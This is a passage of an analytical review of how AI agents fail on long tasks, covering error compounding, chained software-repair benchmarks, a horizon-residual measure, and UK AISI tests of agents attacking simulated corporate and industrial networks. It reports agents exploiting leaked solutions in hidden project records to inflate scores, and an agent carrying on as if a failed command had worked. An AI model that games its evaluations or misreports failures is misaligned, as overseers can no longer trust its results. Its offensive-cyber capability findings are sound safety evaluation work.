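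Other remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models told to reason step by step, but not specially trained to do so, still got worse after a bad history. Telling models to check their previous total helped some of them early on, but the checks used up the context window and introduced new errors. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, because the latest total in a running sum contains everything the model needs from the past. It would not suit tasks that depend on older records, such as running a shop.

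Thinking also let models do many more steps within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six words at that accuracy. The table gives the results for four thinking models from 2025, along with the accuracy per step that the formula implies if the failure rate is constant.

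| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. A test of a few hundred single steps would probably not have ranked these models reliably.

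### Tests from 2026

Later work suggests that thinking does not always protect a model from earlier errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check the solutions, and then asked for a new one. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41%, and two cut it to 30%. Most open models still did substantially worse even when told that the solution was wrong. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on these problems, from 89% without a wrong solution to 88% with one, but on another competition it fell from 91% to 85%.

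So a family of models that seemed immune in the running-sum task was clearly vulnerable here. The most likely reason is that a model adding numbers can ignore its old answers, while Cheng and colleagues told the models to study them. Agents on long projects usually can't ignore their earlier work, because they have to read it and build on it.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied a different kind of damage, a wrong number in the model's history. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records one at a time and numbered each answer. It never lost count in 20 runs. When Serval repeated the runs with one number in the history raised by ten, the model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20. With a reminder of the correct count before every message, it returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20. Under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues,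 counting on correctly from a wrong number is not a new mistake. An early error can evidently ruin a long task even if it does not make further errors more likely.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found a much steeper decline on questions about changing budgets, stocks and schedules. Three older models, including GPT-4o-mini, fell from about 60% accuracy to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. Replacing the conversation with a verified summary of the current state kept accuracy more than 50 percentage points higher. Because the summary shortened the text, removed the model's errors and supplied the correct state, the result supports using a summary but does not show which of these changes mattered.

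In a campaign, a clean record can also do harm. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused agents that had just entered a wrong value in a planning task and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. A truthful note about the mistake, with the right value, raised the share of the next few items completed correctly to 66%, from 51% with an uninformative note. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, possibly because the new model took the item to be finished. Deleting the record of a bad order in a campaign leaves the order in place, but a running sum has no such outside state, so removing an error from the text removes it entirely.

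None of these experiments tests the strongest models of late 2026 with an altered history. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) does show that their performance still falls on longer sequences. It tests models on writing code for simulated three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored roughly a fifth of what they did on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in the Codex CLI harness. But longer chains of events may be harder to simulate at each step, so these results do not show that the models' earlier mistakes caused the decline.

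Recovering from mistakes may also be partly separate from avoiding them. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found only a partial correlation between how far models got along a chain of tasks and how often they recovered from errors. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well though they got only moderately far. The run-length formula does not account for recovery.

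### HORIZON: labelling failures in longer tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* instead leaves the planning to the agents and then tries to identify what went wrong. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. The main agents used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. They made 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed.

The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. In depth extension, they added required steps, such as a permission check before changing a file. In breadth extension, they joined several independent tasks into one. Success rates fell sharply in all four domains, though at different lengths. On the robot tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 96% of the time at the shortest length and 26%, 11% and 4% at the next three. If failures only compounded, it would take about 36 tasks at 96% each to bring success down to 26%, far more than the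 first extension added. The longer tasks were therefore harder for some other reason, perhaps because the robot had to put one cube down before picking up the next.

A language model then read the failed runs and assigned each to one of seven categories of cause. The researchers regard the last three categories in the table as mainly problems of long tasks.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
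| Instruction | The agent puts a block in the matching bowl when the instruction said "mismatching" |
| False assumption | The agent queries a database column that does not exist |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent buys a refurbished item although the instruction to buy new is still in its context |
| Memory limitation | Figures the agent needs to compare have dropped out of its context window |
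| History error accumulation | An early table lacks a filter, and every later analysis reuses it |

Planning errors were the most common label in every domain, from 37% of failures in operating-system tasks to 95% in robot tasks. The robot figure is so high largely because the agent had to write its whole plan in advance for software to carry out, so it had little chance to forget something or mishandle a surprise. Memory limitation accounted for 18% of the GPT model's failures but 2% of Claude's. Claude more often failed to notice changes in the environment or misread its instructions.

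The paper concludes that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. But its published breakdowns are by domain and model, not by task length, so they do not show this shift. They show that planning errors were common in a set of failures that included many long tasks. The large difference between the two models also suggests that the mix of failures depends heavily on the agent.

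The labels are fairly consistent. On 40 failed runs, two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.61 and the model agreed with one human annotator at 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But people can agree on a label without knowing the cause. In one published example, an agent counts errors in some log files, notices that its results file has eight lines instead of seven, opens the file to find out why, and then abruptly counts the files in an unrelated folder. The researchers call this history error accumulation, but forgetting could explain it just as well.

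History error accumulation made up only 0.1% of the operating-system failures and none of the others. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three other agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. Some of this gap must come from the different tasks, but the definitions probably matter more. HORIZON's researchers give a rule for their example runs that favours the nearest cause of the decisive mistake, whereas Sinha and colleagues looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. An agent that repeats a bad search until it runs out of time could count as a planning failure under the first approach and as self-conditioning under the second.

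Only an intervention could settle such a case, for example restarting the agent just before the decisive mistake with a corrected plan or a cleaner history. The running-sum experiment is persuasive because it made that kind of change. It shows that models can fail at persistence even when they don't have to plan, and that their own errors contribute to the failure. But an agent with a command line could finish the task with a few lines of code, and Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

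The experiment also cannot show what share of failures in open work comes from poor execution. A running sum has one correct plan, known to the experimenter in advance, whereas a business has many workable plans, some of which only become visible after the first few months of trading. An evaluator could give one group of agents a good business plan and let another group make their own, but the first group would have to change its plan if a supplier went bankrupt, so the test would again measure planning as well as execution.

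## The same software repairs done separately and in sequence

Programmers keep a record of every change to a project's code, so an evaluator can restore the code as it was before a past repair, have an agent attempt that repair, and run the project's tests on the result. The agent can also attempt several repairs in a row, each on top of its own earlier ones. This setup compares component skill with longer work more directly than METR's tasks or the running sum do, because the repairs are real work and the agent attempts the same ones separately and in sequence.

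### Three bugs in a row

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 chains of bugs from 54 open-source Python projects, 304 bugs in all. Nearly every chain has three bugs, in the order the project's developers fixed them, and the fixes change overlapping code. The researchers kept only chains in which one model, Qwen3.7-Max, could solve more than half of the bugs when it started from correct code, so that a few very hard bugs would not decide the results.

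Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted every chain in three ways. In the first, the agent started each bug with code that already contained the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs. In the second, it started each bug in a new conversation but worked from the code left by its own earlier fixes. In the third, it kept both that code and the conversation. The bug reports and the limits on time and turns were the same in all three.

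The agents solved 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from code they had changed themselves. Keeping the conversation raised the second figure only to 36.9%, and only GPT-5.5 gained noticeably from it. The later bugs were not harder in themselves, since GPT-5.5 solved 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs when it started from correct code. When it carried its own changes forward, it solved 63%, 41% and 28% respectively.

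Jin and colleagues also checked individual failures in the setup that keeps the agent's full record of its work on each bug. Of 663 failures on second and third bugs, 318 (48%) were on bugs that the same agent solved when it started from correct code. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since an agent can solve a bug once and fail the next time from identical code. But chance can't explain the average decline, because success on first bugs was almost the same in every mode.

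When the researchers could trace a failure to a single shared file, the cause was usually something an earlier fix had left out. Omissions outnumbered unnecessary changes by about nine to one. In one chain, the developers had changed five files to fix a bug, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later test then failed, even though the agent had correctly changed the file it was working on at that point. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some bug reports contained no hint of what later tests would require, so part of the decline reflects missing information rather than careless work.

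Ordinary compounding can account for most of the rest. If an agent can solve a later bug only after solving all the earlier ones, its success rate on third bugs should be the product of its success rates on the three bugs done separately. The table compares this prediction with the results on inherited code.

| Model | Separate success on bugs 1, 2 and 3 | Predicted success on bug 3 in sequence | Actual success on bug 3 in sequence |
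|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61%, 70%, 76% | 33% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60%, 68%, 72% | 29% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60%, 64%, 66% | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50%, 62%, 59% | 18% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44%, 49%, 53% | 12% | 15% |

Across all seven models, the predicted success rate averages 23% and the actual rate averages 22%. The prediction's assumption is a little too strict, because agents sometimes solved a third bug after failing an earlier one. A looser assumption would predict somewhat higher success, so success probably fell slightly more than compounding explains. But the fall from 76% to 28% is mostly what one would expect if each repair depends on the ones before it.

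### New features on top of old ones

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used larger stages, grouping the recorded changes to seven projects, written in five programming languages, into 98 milestones. Each milestone is one coherent development goal, and the original developers changed about 27 files to reach it. A planning program assigns a milestone once the agent has submitted that milestone's prerequisites, so the agent doesn't choose its own goals.

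The score for a milestone gives partial credit. It combines the share of required new behaviour that works (recall) with a penalty for breaking things that used to work (precision):

recall = tests fixed / tests that should newly pass

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Agents scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the project's correct code. When they built on their own code, the highest score among 15 combinations of model and harness was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness, and no agent fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

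Recall kept rising steadily as the projects went on, while precision levelled off. The agents could still add features but did not stop old ones from breaking. The scoring rule penalizes such damage heavily. An average milestone has 17 tests that should newly pass and 6,218 that should keep passing. If an agent fixes 15 of the 17 and breaks 30 of the others, which is less than half a percent of them, its precision is only 35% and its score 50%. Damage it never repairs can also lower its later scores, whereas an agent tested on separate milestones starts each one without the earlier damage.

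Deng and colleagues found that, within a given harness, agents that read more of the code tended to score higher. The worst results came from agents that kept editing the same files without running tests. Both habits concern persistence and checking more than planning. These are correlations, though, and a stronger model may have better habits and also score higher for other reasons.

The 80% and 38% scores are both averages of partial credit over many milestones, so the drop from one to the other doesn't measure how much long work reduces an agent's chance of finishing a project. An agent that fully completed 80% of separate milestones would have a 4% chance of completing 14 in a row.

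### Measuring what length adds

Peng and colleagues propose a procedure for separating this kind of compounding from any further loss. An evaluator first divides the campaign into stages and decides how to tell whether the agent has passed each one. For every stage, the evaluator then specifies a checkpoint, which consists of the state of the files, the history the agent sees, the information it receives and its budget. The agent attempts each stage many times from its checkpoint, with the same harness it will use in the campaign. If *q*ᵢ is its success rate on stage *i* when all earlier stages are complete, the predicted chance of completing a campaign of *n* stages is

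*P*(expected) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Next, the agent attempts the whole campaign from the beginning, which gives an observed success rate. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of their ratio:

residual = ln(*P*(expected) / *P*(observed))

A residual of zero means the prediction made from the stages was correct, and a positive one means the agent did worse than predicted. The agent can also do better than predicted, which makes the residual negative, for instance because working on one repair taught it something useful for the next. Peng and colleagues want evaluators to commit to the prediction before they run the campaign, so that nobody can adjust the stages afterwards to get a preferred answer.

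Each of the four repairs succeeds 80% of the time when done separately, so the expected success rate for the sequence is 41%. The observed rate is 10%, about a quarter of the rate expected from the separate repairs, which gives a residual of ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41.

The residual also divides into one part per stage. If *r*ᵢ is the success rate on stage *i* among full runs that have passed every earlier stage, then

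residual = ln(*q*₁/*r*₁) + ln(*q*₂/*r*₂) + … + ln(*q*ₙ/*r*ₙ)

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with contributions of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The table shows the success rates these imply, and how many of 50 full runs would reach each repair.

| Repair | Success from its checkpoint | Contribution to the residual | Success in full runs that reach it | Full runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
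| 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 65% | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 33 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.6 | 44% | 16 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.1 | 72% | 7 |

The third repair contributes most, so an investigator would look there first. But the estimate for the fourth repair is based on only seven runs, and a longer campaign might have no surviving runs by the most important stages.

The number of runs also limits how precisely anyone can measure the total. If the evaluator makes *m* attempts at each stage and *m* full runs, and all the results are independent, the variance of the residual is approximately

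(1 − *q*₁)/(*m* *q*₁) + … + (1 − *q*ₙ)/(*m* *q*ₙ) + (1 − *P*(observed))/(*m* *P*(observed))

With 50 trials of each kind, each repair adds 0.2/(50 × 0.8) = 0.005, and the full runs add 0.9/(50 × 0.1) = 0.18. The total is 0.20, so the standard error is about 0.45 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. The agent clearly does worse than its separate repairs predict, but the factor could be anywhere from 1.7 to 10. The true uncertainty is usually larger, because the separate tests and the full runs use the same tasks and their errors are related.

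Nine tenths of the variance comes from the full runs. Splitting the same 250 trials into 25 for each repair and 150 full runs would halve the variance. The evaluator therefore needs more full runs, even though the cheaper component tests were supposed to replace them.

Peng and colleagues note that *ChainSWE* does not combine its separate results into a prediction for whole chains. But its published results allow a rough one, because Jin and colleagues counted the chains in which an agent solved every bug when it started each one from correct code. Averaged over all models and setups, this was 20.0% of chains. When the agents inherited their own code, they completed 17.0%, so the residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or 0.16. When they also kept their conversations, which is closer to a true end-to-end run, they completed 16.7%, and the residual is 0.18.

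Success on whole chains therefore fell by only about 15%, while success per bug fell by 38%. The per-bug drop is larger because it includes later repairs that an early failure spoiled, whereas a run that completes a chain never has to build on a failed repair. Jin and colleagues consider the chain results less informative, since one missed bug fails the whole chain. But the chain results are the ones that matter for predicting whether an agent will finish a whole project. Each chain is a very short campaign of three bugs, and 100 chains are too few to show which models have larger residuals.

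### How checkpoint comparisons go wrong

Checkpoints can reveal part of the plan, as the instruction to order certain goods did in the shop example. *ChainSWE* and *SWE-Milestone* avoid this bias by supplying the same descriptions in both conditions, but as a result neither can detect a weakness at deciding what to do next, which is a large part of what a campaign requires. Peng and colleagues suggest testing agents both with and without the stage goals.

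Separate and sequential runs can also have different time budgets. If an agent gets an hour for each of four separate repairs but only two hours for the full sequence, its performance on the sequence would look worse for that reason alone. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug in every mode. Peng and colleagues recommend two comparisons where possible, one with equal budgets per stage and one with equal total budgets.

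Making sure that the stages fit together is harder. An agent can pass a stage in a way that makes the next one difficult, and a checkpoint built from the developers' solution will hide this. The clearest example is in *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tested a robot controller rather than a language model. The robot had to grasp a tool, insert it and rotate it. When each step started from an expert's position, the success rates were 98.4%, 92.2% and 99.2%, which multiply to a predicted 90% for the whole task. The robot completed it only 54.5% of the time, a residual of 0.50.

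Nearly all of the loss appeared between grasping and inserting. The robot completed both steps in 55.5% of attempts, probably because it had learned grips that passed the grasping test but were awkward for insertion. The researchers then trained it with a reward that accounted for the next step. Its separate grasping score fell slightly, to 95.7%, but its success on the whole task rose to 85.6%. The predicted rate was 87%, so almost no residual remained. A stricter grasping test might have revealed the problem earlier, so a large residual can come from a poor component test as well as from a missing ability.

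Software agents can have the same problem even when they make no mistakes. Two correct repairs may use different names or data structures, and the tests for the next repair may work with only one of them. When solutions branch like this, or when an agent can go back and repair a failed stage, Peng and colleagues advise replacing the simple product with a simulation of how the agent moves from one state to the next.

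Graders make mistakes too. Peng and colleagues cite an audit that disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from hand-written tests and 32.4% of those from tests inherited from old code changes, the kind *ChainSWE* relies on. A grader that rejects one correct repair in ten would lower a prediction for four repairs by about a third. The error mostly cancels out if the same grader judges every stage of the full run, but if a better test judges only the final result, the error makes the residual too small and could hide a real shortfall.

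Finally, two reasonable choices of checkpoint may give residuals with opposite signs, in which case Peng and colleagues would report the range and draw no conclusion. They checked nine studies, including *ChainSWE*, *SWE-Milestone*, HORIZON and the running-sum experiment with altered histories. None carries out the whole procedure or tests whether its findings hold under a different choice of checkpoints.

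### Partial credit when nobody finishes

If every full run fails, the observed rate is zero and the residual has no finite value. Such failure is common on hard tasks, so some evaluators give partial credit for progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides 46 long tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis or reproducing an experiment, into subtasks. An agent's score on a task is the weighted average of its subtask scores, from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.95 counts as solving the task.

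Across 17 models, 6.4% of runs solved their task, and 30.8% scored below 0.05. The remaining 62.8% made some progress that pass-or-fail grading would have missed. For example, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 solved no tasks, but their average scores were 0.25 and 0.10.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on 77 tasks with a three-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 48.1% of the tasks and earning an average score of 0.69. In 30 of the tasks, the agent had to reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program from examples. On these, the average score across all models was 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit.

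A gap of this size does not show that agents are bad at finishing, because an agent with an 80% chance of passing each of six equally weighted, independent checks will score 0.80 on average but pass all six only 26% of the time. Partial credit also can't replace the success rates in Peng and colleagues' formula. An agent that scores 0.65 on every run never finishes, yet it has the same average score as an agent that scores 1 on 65% of runs and 0 on the rest.

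The benchmark shows how strongly a time limit can affect a comparison between models. The researchers graded progress every 30 minutes and found that 42% of solutions came after the first hour. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked eighth with the three-hour limit but would have ranked 13th with a one-hour limit. Speed explains part of this, since the slowest model took 141 seconds per step and the fastest took 23. Whenever an agent claimed to be finished, the harness also checked its work and restarted it if the claim was false. In a real campaign, an agent would often have to discover for itself that its work was incomplete.

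### Condensed histories and failing runs

A residual shows where success falls short, but not why. The shortfall may even appear at a later stage than its cause. For example, the third repair may fail because the agent left out part of the first.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to infer causes from full runs. The researchers gave agents 20 projects, such as building a C compiler or a payments service, that they estimated would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They ran each of 13 combinations of model and harness five times per project, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

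Some of these runs used Terminus-2, the harness that summarises older text. It condensed the history in 71 runs, and none of them passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. If the two groups had been alike in every other way and condensing had made no difference, the chance of no passes among the 71 would have been about one in 750.

But the groups were not alike, because the harness condenses a history only after it has grown long, which happens when a project is large or an agent is stuck. Summaries may have removed something the agents needed, or the runs may already have been failing when the harness wrote the summaries. Peng and colleagues point out that the figures can't distinguish these explanations.

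The same problem affects the link between repetition and failure. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest streak of identical tool calls in a run increased. Repetition wastes time and so may cause failure, but an agent that is already stuck is also likely to repeat itself.

Desai and colleagues used a language model to classify 526 failures that it could attribute to the agent. In 42% of them the agent submitted code that did not work, and in 31% it ran out of time. The researchers had not told the agents the time limit, so some of the timeouts may reflect missing information rather than bad planning. Signs of inadequate checking also appeared in 99.6% of the failures. This fits the finding in *SWE-Milestone* that agents do badly when they edit without testing, but it is weak support, because a failed run nearly always contains an error that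 a better check would have caught.

An experiment would have to change the history in some runs and leave it unchanged in otherwise similar runs. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to this. It reset the code environment once during long data analyses and compared accuracy on later questions with accuracy in runs without a reset. With the reset, accuracy was higher on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and lower on tasks where it had been doing well. However, the study grouped the tasks by accuracy on the same questions it used for the comparison. Even if the reset did nothing, tasks with unusually bad results would tend to improve on a second attempt, and those with unusually good results would tend to get worse.

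### Forty repairs in one session

Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, tested how a long history affects agents attempting up to 40 repairs to the same project in one session. Before each repair, the harness restored the project to the correct starting code but kept the conversation and the agent's own notes and scripts. An early failure could therefore harm later repairs only through what the agent remembered or had saved. The researchers also ran sequences of up to 20 tasks for a personal assistant on a simulated phone, where changes to emails, contacts and calendars carried over as well.

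Three models solved similar shares of the repairs separately, between 50.4% and 53.8%. In long sessions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed close to their separate results, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost an average of 5.9 percentage points across the repairs and two sets of phone tasks, and at least 5.3 points on each. Agents with similar scores on separate tasks performed differently in sequence, as the separate-ability view predicts. But the evidence comes from a fairly small loss in one of the three models. Froger and colleagues mention that DeepSeek V4 Pro is also worse than Opus 4.6 at finding information in long texts, a skill that a short test can measure.

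The long sessions changed how all three models worked, even when their average success barely moved. They wrote 20% to 60% less, read fewer files and started editing sooner. Often they were reusing what they already knew about the project, but sometimes they reused mistakes. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then used it again in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Runs that used scripts with fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had everything. Results also became less repeatable. GPT-5.4's average on the repairs fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of repairs it got right in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

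Carrying knowledge forward can also inflate a score. In a pilot that Froger and colleagues excluded, a faulty setup left the developers' solutions in the project's hidden records. Agents working in long sessions found the solutions during the early tasks and had a 100% success rate by the third task. Agents that started each task afresh never found them. Comparing the two would have produced a large negative residual unrelated to good planning.

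Froger and colleagues also varied the size of the context window, which gives better evidence about summarised histories than *SWE-Marathon* does. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the harness summarised older repairs. With a million tokens, it could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, and every model did worse, so summarising was evidently better here than keeping everything. With the larger window, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower than when it did the repairs separately, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower and DeepSeek V4 Pro 15.1 points lower. But summarising too early can also hurt. On the phone tasks, a window of only 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points even when each task had its own session. In *ChainSWE*, whose chains are much shorter, the decline per bug was 40% for agents that used summaries and 33% for agents that kept the full text.

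The most informative part of the study is an experiment in which Froger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on assistant tasks in four ways. All four versions practised the same tasks, but some started each task in a fresh session and others after about 100,000 tokens of earlier work. Some also did one task at a time, while others did six in a row. The table shows how well each version then did at software repairs, which were not part of this training.

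| Training | Separate repairs | Repairs in one session | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| One task, fresh session | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Six tasks in a row, fresh session | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| One task after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

The best version gained only about two points on separate repairs but more than 16 in long sessions. Ordinary training on single tasks did not improve performance in long sessions. At least in this model, then, performance in long sessions can improve greatly while scores on the component tasks hardly change. A forecaster who saw only the scores on separate repairs would have thought the five versions nearly identical.

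But practice at single tasks after a long history produced almost all of the gain, and adding a sequence of tasks raised success by less than one point. The model seems to have improved at working with a long record of earlier activity, much of it unsuccessful, rather than at planning across tasks. Each repair came with its own instructions and didn't depend on the others, so there was little to plan. An evaluator could measure this skill fairly easily by placing a long history before an ordinary short task, instead of starting each component test from a clean record.

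## Simulated and real attacks on computer networks

To take over a company's network, an intruder has to find out what is on it, move from one machine to the next and abandon routes that turn out to be closed. The coding experiments supplied instructions for each repair, but an intruder has to work out the stages alone. Security evaluators have tested several models on both single skills and whole operations, so their results can help show whether performance on one predicts performance on the other.

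### Puzzles and ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures individual skills with capture-the-flag puzzles. Each puzzle is a small, self-contained system with a weakness, and the agent passes if it retrieves hidden text called the flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty. The easiest puzzles suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest require more than ten years of experience. Only 8 of the 70 puzzles that AISI uses for comparisons over time are at the hardest level.

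AISI tests agents on whole operations in ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from beginning to end. "The Last Ones" simulates a small corporate network with about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. In both, the steps form a chain, the agent starts with access to the network, and AISI has planted weaknesses that make the attack possible.

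AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the corporate attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

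In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it solved 73% of the expert puzzles, while no model had solved any puzzle at that level a year earlier. It finished the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 at the same budget of 100 million tokens. It did not finish the industrial attack, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so this failure is not evidence that it can't attack industrial equipment.

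AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10. With samples this small, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the difference between three and six could easily be chance.

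### Thirty-two unequal steps

If each of the 32 steps in the corporate attack had the same chance of success, a completion rate of 30% would imply a success rate of about 96% per step (0.30^(1/32)). A completion rate of 60% would imply about 98%.

But some steps take much longer than others. The best run in the seven-model study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). Those steps would take an expert an average of about 16 minutes each, compared with about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

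The 14-hour estimate also changed, and by April AISI was using 20 hours for the same attack. That revision would have raised a time horizon based on this range by 43% without any change in the agents.

An agent that always passes 31 steps and passes the other one 30% of the time also has a completion rate of 30%. An average of 96% per step would suggest that the agent is generally unreliable, when it lacks only one skill. The average also depends on how the designers divide the attack into steps. The newer Mythos Preview completed the seven-step industrial range in 3 out of 10 attempts, which implies an average of only 84% per step, but the designers could have raised that figure by dividing the same attack into 14 smaller steps.

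The early steps were probably easier than the later ones, judging from where the failed runs stopped. The ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in all. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the other seven stopped after an average of about 18. If the chance of success had been a constant 96% at each step, the failed runs would have stopped after about 12. Some runs, though, may have stopped because they used up their tokens.

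### What a larger budget buys

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model completed the corporate attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no successes and might have concluded that the agents couldn't carry out a long plan. The effect was smaller on the puzzles, where agents solved about 8% only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

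According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many earlier models soon stopped benefiting from extra budget because they lost track of the situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long periods. Models released from November 2025 could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Although AISI gave the agents a tool that condensed their history, it compared models in the same type of harness, so the improvement seems to come at least partly from the models.

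This is evidence of persistence, one of the abilities a campaign requires. A model that got worse as its errors piled up would gain little from another 40 million tokens. However, a larger token budget also allows more guesses. An agent with a 5% chance of getting past an obstacle on each try will succeed within 10 tries 40% of the time, and within 50 tries 92% of the time. It can do this without a plan, as long as it can notice that a try has failed and make another.

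Such failures are unusually easy to detect on computers. AISI found that more computation helped most where agents could check their own work, as in programming and security. Extra computation did little on HealthBench, a medical benchmark where every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. A shopkeeper who sets a bad price may not find out for weeks and can't try again with the same customers, so persistence in a simulated network may not carry over to running a business.

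Retries also weaken the compounding view, which assumes that a failure is final. An agent can fail at a step twenty times and still complete the attack, as long as none of the failures does lasting damage. Some failures evidently do cause such damage. AISI and the security company Irregular found that as they raised the budget, the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) fell at first and then rose. They attribute the rise to runs in which the agent had already made a fatal error, gone down a fruitless path or met a problem it couldn't solve.

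AISI also fits time horizons to its puzzles, using the same basic method as METR but reporting the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons, with 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well.

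These figures depend heavily on the token budget. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 and made the growth trend across the past year's models about 60% steeper. If the longest puzzle still takes 12 hours, as it did when AISI published its doubling times, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. At that time, AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on estimates for the rest.

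Only six puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, using no more than 2.5 million tokens each. The corporate attack would take an expert perhaps twice as long, but it needed at least twelve times as many tokens, and even the newer version of the model failed in 4 of 10 attempts. A forecast for 20-hour tasks based on the puzzle results would probably have been too optimistic, though six puzzles are little evidence for any forecast.

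### Zero Energy

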